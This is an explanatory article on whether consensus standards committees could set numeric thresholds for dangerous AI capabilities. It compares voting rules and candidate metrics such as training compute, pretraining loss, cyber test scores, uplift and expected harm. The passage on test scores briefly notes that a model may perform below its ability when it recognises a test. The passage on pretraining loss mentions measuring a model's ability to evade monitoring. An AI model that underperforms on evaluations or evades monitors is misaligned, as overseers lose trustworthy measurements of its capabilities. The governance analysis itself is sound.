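# Can Consensus Standards Processes Set Quantitative Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities?

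## What a threshold, a standard and a consensus process are

A threshold is a point, chosen in advance, at which further action is required. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, a delay or a narrower release. The practice became an international commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, and 16 AI developers each committed to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The summit produced no shared list of such points, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no authoritative, generally accepted list had appeared since.

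In many other fields, standards committees set at least some of the numeric thresholds. On these committees, engineers, officials, company staff and other interested people agree on a technical text under published rules. Each committee usually belongs to a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Most AI standards so far describe procedures rather than numeric thresholds. The question is whether such committees could set numeric thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, or for the risk those capabilities create.

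### Compute, capability and risk thresholds, and red lines

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Developers can forecast a model's training compute before training starts, but it is only a rough indicator of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

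A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. OpenAI's policy has one for cyberattacks, called "Critical". A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model had crossed this threshold, the first of its models to do so. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" for a capability paired with the safeguards that would make it acceptable. Below, the term means the capability alone, and safeguards are treated as a consequence of crossing the threshold.

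A risk threshold is a limit on how probable and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible equivalent for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y unspecified, and in 2024 they found no company with clear limits of this sort.

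Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is fairly close in form to a risk threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering models that give enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with having no such model. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. The threshold gives no figure for "severe". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do, defining catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. However, they don't specify a probability, which a risk threshold also needs.

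"Red line" is the most loosely defined of these terms. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a threshold for capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and adds that no definition is universally accepted. Self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, came up as an example in the public consultation that accompanied the survey.

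### The six parts of a threshold

Any threshold that works in practice has six parts, and an everyday limit shows them more clearly than AI does.

| Part | What it settles | Drink-driving in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity counted | What the number measures | Alcohol in the driver's blood |
| Test method | How anyone obtains a reading | A breath machine, or laboratory analysis of a blood sample |
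| Levels | How the scale divides into grades | Sentencing bands: a higher reading brings a longer ban |
| Limit value | Which number separates acceptable from unacceptable | 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood, under a 1967 Act |
| Revision rule | Who may change the number, and how | Ministers, by regulation; Scotland went down to 50 in 2014 |
| Consequence | What must follow a crossing | Prosecution and a driving ban |

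Different people can supply different rows of the table. A chemist can certify a breathalyser without having a view on what the legal alcohol limit should be. After Scotland lowered its limit, a driver there could be charged for a breath reading that was still legal in England.

OpenAI's Critical threshold also has all six parts, but its limit value is stated in words, not numbers. The quantity is skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the policy has a lower level called High. In testing, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. Because those problems might have been in the training data, OpenAI then built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. In separate expert-led sessions, the model assembled a complete attack that broke out of a hardened browser. As a consequence, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened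 its protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September. The policy's limit refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and gives no count of systems or success rate, so the finding that Astra had crossed the threshold was a judgement on the evidence as a whole.

Other company policies have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one that names the biology benchmarks its developer will run but not the accuracy that would cause concern, so it gives a test method without a limit value. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, treats xAI and Magic as exceptions because they use quantitative benchmarks heavily.

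The comparison with other fields goes part by part from here, because a committee might manage some of the six and not the rest.

### Who writes the rules, and what consensus means

A standards body drafts and approves standards, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory. Regulators and legislatures make technical regulations. They can also make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it in a rule, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out.

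An industry association acts for its members. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers set up, publishes briefs on how they manage severe risks, and outsiders have no vote on the text. A company policy comes from a single developer, which writes it, applies it and can change it. In this field, a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger is usually called a frontier safety framework. Anterola and colleagues record that version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework described a worrying level of cyber capability but put off fixing the threshold, and that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

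One project can involve all of these roles. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). INCITS, a standards developer that ANSI accredits, runs the work. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director endorsed the project in the same announcement, but that does not make the association the author, because the text also needs agreement from the others who join the committee.

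The usual definition of consensus comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, and Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces it in *consensus* (2013). Consensus is general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". It also requires a process that tries to take every party's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note to the definition, consensus need not imply unanimity.

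Under the current Directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the two bodies' rulebook for technical work, the committee's leadership judges whether opposition is "sustained" and whether an interest is "important". The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but they need not succeed. They may record the objection and proceed, and the objector may appeal. Formal ballots come later, under their own voting rules. A single AI developer therefore cannot veto a proposed limit, but the chair faces a much harder decision if most developers oppose it.

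### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard lists steps that an organisation must carry out, such as testing each model for cyber capabilities before release and recording the results. A performance standard specifies a result, often as a number. For example, it might prohibit releasing a model without a given safeguard if the model solves more than a set number of tasks on a given test.

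Performance standards are attractive because outsiders can check the results and compare firms, while each firm can choose its own methods. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, standards bodies should, wherever appropriate, prefer performance requirements to design requirements, which specify how to build a product. The agreement does not compare performance requirements with process requirements.

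In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied rules on food safety, chemical accidents and pollution. They observe that a regulator can intervene when a firm plans, when it acts or when its output appears. Rules aimed at planning, which they call management-based, suit industries where firms differ greatly and harmful output is hard to monitor. The firm usually knows more about its own hazards than the regulator does, and managers may comply more readily with rules they wrote themselves.

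In their food-safety case, the US Department of Agriculture required each meat and poultry processor in 1996 to analyse its hazards, find the points in production where it could control them, and set its own limit for each point. A process rule can therefore lead firms to set many numerical limits. Frontier safety frameworks follow roughly the same pattern, and Anterola and colleagues describe two problems that can result: outsiders cannot compare thresholds that rest on private tests, and once one company adopts a weaker trigger, its competitors come under pressure to match it.

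### Three answers

Disagreement about what committees can do centres on the limit value, and on whether the science is ready for one.

The most ambitious answer is that committees can set the numbers, including the limit itself. Anterola and colleagues offer a method in which every company would share the same minimum thresholds and the same way of measuring. They derive a cyber threshold from expected harm and one for automated AI research from the observed rate of AI progress. Many of the cyber inputs are the researchers' own illustrative values, so the paper makes a stronger case for the method than for any particular figure. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* also names safety thresholds for frontier models as a suitable subject for a standard. However, it proposes a group of eleven like-minded signatories as the forum, and it rates a globally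 inclusive process low on both speed and expertise.

A more modest answer is that committees would supply the test and the levels, and a public authority would choose the acceptable limit. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds", since the choice means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much mitigation may cost, and settling how to treat uncertainty about both. Expertise in measurement does not resolve these questions. The survey by Schuett and colleagues partly supports this answer. Its 166 experts firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (an average of −1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2) and leaned against governments acting alone (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). These results favour sharing the work but do not establish who should do which part.

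The remaining answer is that numeric thresholds are premature and standards should set process rules for now. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators could draw on empirical data and well-understood failures. AI has little such history and may fail in ways nobody has seen, though the Forum accepts that risk thresholds could become more useful if estimates improve. Anterola and colleagues also tried their method on biological weapons and found too little data to support a number. Many experts seem undecided, as 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or at least use numeric ranges, the highest such share for any statement in the survey.

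Waiting also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* objects that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns about developers who judge a model by the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline rises with each new generation of models, every release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

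## How a consensus committee decides, and how a number drops out

Suppose a national standards body wants an international standard to include this sentence: "A developer shall apply safeguard S to any model that solves more than 20 of the 50 tasks in test T." The test, the safeguard and the number are hypothetical. The actual procedure that committees use to agree on a standard helps to explain why such a sentence could be published without its number.

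At ISO and IEC, the proposal would go to SC 42, their joint subcommittee for AI. Its members are national bodies with one vote each. Active members are called participating members, or P-members, and the rest are observers. The rules come from a new edition of the ISO/IEC Directives. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) gives its starting date as 5 October 2026.

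### From proposal to publication

Under the Directives of ISO/IEC, the sentence would go through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What the draft needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote on starting the project | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two thirds of P-members voting, and at least four or five that promise experts |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
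| Committee | National bodies comment on successive drafts | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | No further vote |

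The default periods for voting and comment add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting and revision. The chief executive's office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless it grants one extension of up to 12 months. Time spent on interlaboratory testing does not count towards the limit. That exception would help a committee setting a numeric threshold, because several laboratories would need to run test T on the same model before the committee could trust a score of 20. After publication, committees typically revise a standard every five years, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, though they can reopen it sooner.

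The sentence must also satisfy the drafting rules in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (2021). Every requirement has to be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A standard also must not specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Test T would meet this condition if it gave repeatable scores. A limit on the yearly probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe probably would not, because nobody could check within months whether a developer had met it.

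At the enquiry vote, a national body that objects only to the number 20 must accept or oppose the whole draft, because it may not vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text. The working group knows this and has a deadline, so it has good reason to remove a disputed number before the vote. No ballot would then show that anyone had rejected the number.

### Twenty-two in favour, eight against

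Suppose the sentence is still in the draft at the enquiry vote. Thirty P-members vote and no observers do. Twenty-two approve (73%), and eight object (27%) because their countries' producers would fail the limit. Approval is above the required two thirds, but the draft fails because opposition is above one quarter. If one objector had switched sides, opposition would have been 23% and the draft would have passed. When only P-members vote, the cap on opposition effectively raises the required majority from two thirds to three quarters.

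Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical comments. If one of the eight had abstained, the draft would have passed with 24% against. "Our producers would fail" is a commercial reason, so each objector would also need a technical one, for example that the 50 tasks don't resemble real attacks. If the committee's leaders doubt that a comment is technical, they take it up with the national body, and an unresolved dispute goes to the technical management board. Requiring technical comments excludes votes cast purely in protest, but a determined objector can usually find a technical argument against a new test, and the argument may be correct.

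A process clause could replace the sentence: "The organisation shall determine, document and review the number of tasks at which it applies safeguard S." No producer would fail this clause by having a capable model, so the eight members would lose their reason to object and the draft would pass.

After a failed enquiry vote, the chair can circulate a revised draft, return to the committee stage, cancel the project or convert the draft into a Technical Specification. Conversion could also keep the number in the document, since a Technical Specification can contain requirements, including numeric ones. It needs approval from two thirds of the P-members voting and has no cap on opposition, so 22 votes to 8 would be enough. However, ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications on the same subject, so the eight objectors could seek support for a rival document with a limit of 35.

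This happened in May 2016, when a minority blocked a draft of ISO 45001, a standard on how organisations manage health and safety at work. SGS's *ISO 45001 Update* (2016) reported 71% in favour, 28% against and 1% abstaining. EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* (2016) recounts that the committee received about 3,000 comments and held long discussions on how to define a worker and whether the text should state that legal requirements come first. The committee chose to hold a second vote rather than publish a weaker type of document. That vote passed in July 2017 by 57 to 7, with 8 abstentions, according to Safety Solutions' *ISO 45001 update* (2017). In 2013, the committee had planned to finish in three years.

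ISO 45001 is a process standard and these disputes were about words, so taking out a number improves a draft's chances but does not guarantee quick passage. The delay also had a benefit, since opposition fell from 28% to 11% of the votes that counted.

### The same vote under other rules

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies preparing standards to support the EU AI Act, give larger countries more weight. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. Twenty-two votes out of 30 easily pass the first test, but the eight countries that object could still block the limit if they include a few of the most populous ones. CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes.

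When the European Commission has requested a standard, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for members in the European Economic Area (EEA). They introduced this practice for decisions launched from 10 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). If the EEA members approve the standard but the full membership does not, it still passes. If the full membership approves it but the EEA members do not, the technical board seeks consensus, and if there is none, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. Objectors outside the EEA therefore can't block a limit that the Commission has asked for and the EEA members support.

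In the United States, ANSI (2025) lets each standards developer propose its own definition of consensus. Its example is a two-thirds vote in which a majority of the committee takes part, with no separate cap on opposition. ANSI (2026) kept these requirements unchanged. Under the example rule, 22 votes to 8 would be enough, but the developer would first have to report each unresolved objection to the whole committee so that members could reconsider their votes.

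ANSI's traditional criterion for safety standards also caps each interest category, such as producers, at a third of the committee's seats. On a committee of 30, ten producers who voted together against a strict limit would lose by 20 to 10, because 20 is exactly the two thirds needed to pass it. They would block it if they found one ally or if one of the other 20 members abstained. The cap does prevent producers from passing a weak limit alone.

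ANSI requires no test for dominance until someone with a direct and material interest complains in writing that one group dominates. A 2026 dispute about forensic document examiners shows the limits of this remedy. According to ANSI (2026), the appellant blamed an unbalanced committee for abandoning a flexible training rule, which required the equivalent of at least 24 months full-time within four years. The developer, the Academy Standards Board (ASB, 2026), pointed out that two appeal panels had already rejected the charge of domination, and argued that a procedural appeal does not cover technical content or antitrust claims. On that view, a person who thinks a limit is too weak must show that the committee broke its procedures.

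The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, decides by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group reaches rough consensus once it has properly considered every technical objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. A chair may ask participants to hum for or against a proposal, but only to decide where to start the discussion. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred supporters cannot override a handful of people when nobody has answered their warning that a protocol will congest the network. In another, the chair sets aside the objections of a hundred people, mostly recruited from a single company, because they have no reply to the group's reasoning.

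At the IETF, eight objectors might well lose if their only complaint was that their producers would fail. But a single engineer who showed that test T gave different scores for the same model would be entitled to an answer, even if everyone else liked the limit. The method works well for faults in a test but is less suited to choosing between 20 tasks and 30, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable. Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations food-standards body, has sometimes decided disputed limits by simple majority vote instead.

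### How drafters soften a number

A committee that expects trouble does not have to delete the number. It can keep part of the sentence and weaken the rest.

| Edit | What the text might become | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move it to an informative annex | "Some developers use 20 tasks as the trigger for safeguard S." | Nobody has to follow it |
| Let the organisation decide | "The organisation shall determine the number of tasks at which it applies safeguard S." | A developer can choose 45 and comply |
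| Leave it to national choice | "The number is 20 unless national rules specify another." | The same model needs the safeguard in some countries only |
| Widen it with a tolerance | "The number is 20, with an allowance of 5 for variation between runs." | A model that solves 25 tasks needs no safeguard |

In ISO and IEC standards, informative text helps readers understand a document but creates no obligation. Drafters can also remove an obligation from the main text by changing "shall", which marks a requirement, to "should", which marks a recommendation.

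Letting the organisation set its own value is harder to reconcile with the ISO/IEC drafting rules. A standard may let suppliers state their own values if it specifies how to measure them, but not for health and safety requirements. A clause about the organisation's conduct seems to avoid this restriction because it sets no requirement for the product. It is also easy to verify, since an auditor only has to check that the company chose a number and wrote it down. The rule on verifiability is meant to keep out vague wording, but it also encourages drafters to specify procedures where nobody has a trusted test.

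National options are legitimate where laws, climates or economies differ. ISO/IEC want committees to keep such options few and to justify them. Their example is a requirement that applies only in regions below a certain temperature. Geography is a weaker reason to vary a limit on AI capabilities, because people in one country can often use a model released in another.

Some tolerance is legitimate too, since no test gives exactly the same reading every time. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022) offers guidance on deciding whether a value meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. The important choice is who gets the benefit of the doubt. Suppose the standard sets a limit of 20 tasks on test T, and scores vary by 5 tasks in either direction. If an inspector must prove that a model is over the limit, the model can score 25 without consequences. If the developer must prove that it is under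 the same limit, any score above 15 triggers the safeguard.

### Who attends, who pays and who has the data

National bodies nominate the experts who write the draft, and those experts usually need an employer or sponsor to pay for their time and travel for several years. A developer whose product is at stake can justify that cost more easily than a university or a consumer group. In the United States, some standards developers fund consumer representatives, although ANSI does not require them to (ANSI, 2025). A fund to support consumer participation has existed since May 2022. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes standards bodies in general as industry-led, and adds that ISO and IEC sell their standards for income, so most of the texts are behind a paywall.

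Much of the influence of companies that build frontier AI would come from what they know. They would not necessarily control the vote, since most of them are in the United States and China, which have two votes between them on an ISO committee, far short of a quarter of 30. But to defend 20 tasks against 15 or 30, a committee would need to know how many tasks current models solve with their safeguards off, how much the scores vary between runs, what safeguard S costs and how often people have tried to misuse earlier models. Developers hold most of this information. A company whose next model would fail has little reason to share it, and one whose model would pass may still want to protect commercial secrets. The other members must then choose a number without that evidence, and an objector can fairly call their choice arbitrary.

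Government testers could fill part of this gap. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that the UK's institute evaluates models itself, and proposes that such institutes bring their expertise to standards work. In 2024 the paper found that the institutes had taken little part. They can measure capabilities if developers give them access, but would still depend on companies for much of the evidence on costs and misuse.

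### Why use consensus at all

The engineers who know how a test can fail often work for the companies it would constrain. If a committee excluded them, it might adopt a limit that developers could meet by training a model on the test tasks. Requiring the committee to answer objections exposes such faults before publication, and Resnick's congestion example shows why a majority should not be able to ignore objections. ANSI's limit on each interest category is meant to let these engineers take part without controlling the committee.

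Agreement also makes people more likely to use the resulting standard. A voluntary limit that passed over the objections of every major developer might change very little until a government made it binding. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC members must adopt an approved standard nationally and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. EU law adds an incentive, because products that meet a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law it supports (European Union, 2012). Under the same regulation, the requirements in that law should be precise so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them.

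Trade law also favors standards set by consensus. The World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers presume that a national safety regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard. To count as international, a standard should come from a process that meets six principles, including openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. A government could more easily defend applying a capability limit to foreign developers if the number came from such a process. But the rules cover trade in goods, and it is unclear how far they apply to an AI model offered as an online service.

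## What could be counted in AI, from training compute to expected harm

A committee has to agree on what to measure before it can debate a number. The hypothetical clause about test T counted the tasks that a model solves. Other proposals measure the computation used to train a model, its error in predicting text, the help it gives people, or the harm expected from its release.

| Quantity | Unit | Who can measure it | Earliest reading |
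|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) | The developer; outsiders can estimate it | Before training, as a forecast |
| Pretraining loss | Average error in predicting text | The developer | During the first stage of training |
| Test score | Share of tasks solved | Anyone with enough access to the model | When a working model exists |
| Uplift | Difference between people with and without the model | A team that can recruit and supervise volunteers | After a trial with a working model |
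| Expected harm | Dollars or deaths per year | Risk modellers, using other people's data and judgement | Once the developer has a release plan |

The quantities at the top are easier to measure, but they have a weaker connection to danger.

### Training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to correct the parameters, which takes about four more. This gives the usual approximation:

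training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold, although the extra text would hardly make it more dangerous.

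The formula leaves several choices that the drafters of a standard would have to settle. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute. The drafters would also have to decide whether to count the compute used for abandoned runs, for generating training text with other models, and for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in the revoked federal order, and counts later training as well as the original run. Crossing the European or Californian threshold brings extra duties for the developer but does not make the model illegal.

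The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Schuett and colleagues received comments from 45 people in a public consultation alongside their survey. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 14 warned that a fixed figure soon becomes outdated, though 19 liked compute because it allows a check before deployment.

The last warning looks well founded. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, often far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss them unless later training pushed them over it.

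Developers can also stay under a training-compute threshold by improving a model in other ways, such as cleaning their data, training a small model on a larger one's answers, or letting the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it. Most of these techniques are ordinary good engineering, so a regulator could not easily treat them as evasion.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that would capture some of these improvements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training and the one in which they process the most text. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave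 every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which puts the same measure on another scale.

Pachocki wants "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development" and expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would commit not to cross the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The proposal is unusually close to standards work because it involves a shared measure, a limit and a condition for crossing it.

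Loss per token, however, depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 14. If the first splits the passage into 20 tokens and the second into 25, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, and only the second appears to have passed a limit of 0.60. A committee could address this by measuring loss per character on a common set of texts, as long as developers kept those texts out of their training data.

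Kaplan (2026) raises more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

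Kaplan adds that a developer could worsen its loss figure with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more likely source of misbehaviour. Better units would not solve either problem. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

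Both men published their companies' loss curves, which developers rarely share. The two competitors released this data within two weeks, without a standards body asking them to. A committee would need such data to defend any limit.

### Test scores

A test score measures what the finished model can do, including whatever it gained from reinforcement learning, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on TLO, a simulated corporate network that an attacker must work through in 32 steps. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the whole attack, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it six times. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

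Their lowest threshold is any completion rate above zero. They chose zero partly for a diplomatic reason, since a limit of 5% would need a defence and a change from "never" to "sometimes" is harder to dispute. To guard against a lucky run, they also require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but this adds no protection because a single success always puts it above zero. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average would have about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. The number of attempts therefore acts as a hidden limit, and developers would have reason to argue over it.

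Tests also become less useful as models improve. The best models already scored about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so it could no longer distinguish between them. A standard that gave only a test's name could also allow results from different tasks and testing setups. On CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, the top score on the full 1,507 tasks was about 20%, while OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset with its own testing setup.

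TLO gives every model the same foothold in the network, so it does not measure how well a model can break in. It also does not measure how many criminals would attempt an attack or what they would steal. Developers can lower a score by giving the model poor tools or few attempts, and a model may perform below its ability if it recognises the test. How repeatable the scores are is a separate problem.

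### Uplift in human studies

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare their results on the same task. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise that tested the planning of biological attacks this way and found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans.

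Anthropic has come closest to setting a numerical threshold. It ran trials on expert laboratory protocols and set the threshold in advance at twice the comparison group's score. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the comparison group, and with Opus 4.5 the factor was 1.97. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether the true factor for Opus 4.5 was below two or whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful.

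Measured uplift depends heavily on the comparison group. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares it with a world without generative AI. A company that compared its model with last month's best competitor would find much less uplift. The result also depends on the choice of volunteers, since experts may need little help and complete beginners may fail even with it.

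The same ratio can also describe effects of very different sizes. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% and raising it from 30% to 60% both double it, but the second increase is thirty times as large in percentage points. Anthropic's factor applies to scores for written protocols. In biology, a person with a better protocol still has to obtain materials and work with them successfully. Researchers cannot ethically carry out the whole process, so part of the measurement will always be an estimate.

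### Expected harm

Expected harm includes the number of attempts and the damage from each success, both of which uplift leaves out. It also depends on how the model is released, and would be much higher if anyone could download the model than if only the developer's staff could use it. This is sensible, but it means that a laboratory cannot measure expected harm by testing the model alone.

The inputs are hard to find. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they regard as a lower bound. Their results rise in proportion to the starting figure, so using the FBI's total with the same model and the same tests would give an answer about thirty times smaller. There is no comparable starting figure for biological attacks,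 because sophisticated ones are so rare that nobody has observed how often they happen, how often they succeed or how much harm they typically do. One participant in the consultation by Schuett and colleagues made the same point, saying that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

An average can also hide the disasters that worry people most. A guaranteed loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected harm. A committee could require separate figures for ordinary and catastrophic losses, but the catastrophic figure would be based on even less data.

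### What the companies wrote down

METR found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company policies, a count cited by Anterola and colleagues. The three best-known sets of thresholds are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. The table paraphrases them from OpenAI's framework of April 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's (September 2025) and version 3.2 of Anthropic's (April 2026).

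| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems, or devises novel attacks | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Biology | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop a dangerous new threat, or does the whole process itself | Enough uplift for actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Lower: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper: significant help towards damage far beyond COVID-19 |
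| Automated AI research | Critical: among other signs, a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating" | Two years of progress in one |

The lower biology thresholds are similar enough to suggest a common one, but the cyber thresholds are much further apart. GPT-5.5 finished TLO in two of ten attempts in April 2026, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview, released the same month, finished in three of ten attempts in an April evaluation and six in a later one. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it did not require any measures for that model's release on cyber grounds.

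Automated AI research is the area with the most numbers. Three months of progress at five times the usual speed puts a developer 12 months ahead of the trend, as does making two years of progress in one. Anterola and colleagues use this match to propose a shared threshold of five times the trend for at least three months, which assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three. They chose OpenAI's version because it takes a more capable model to reach it, which makes the shared minimum the more lenient of the two. The threshold also has a practical drawback, because a developer could confirm that it had crossed it only after three months of very rapid progress, when a warning would be late.

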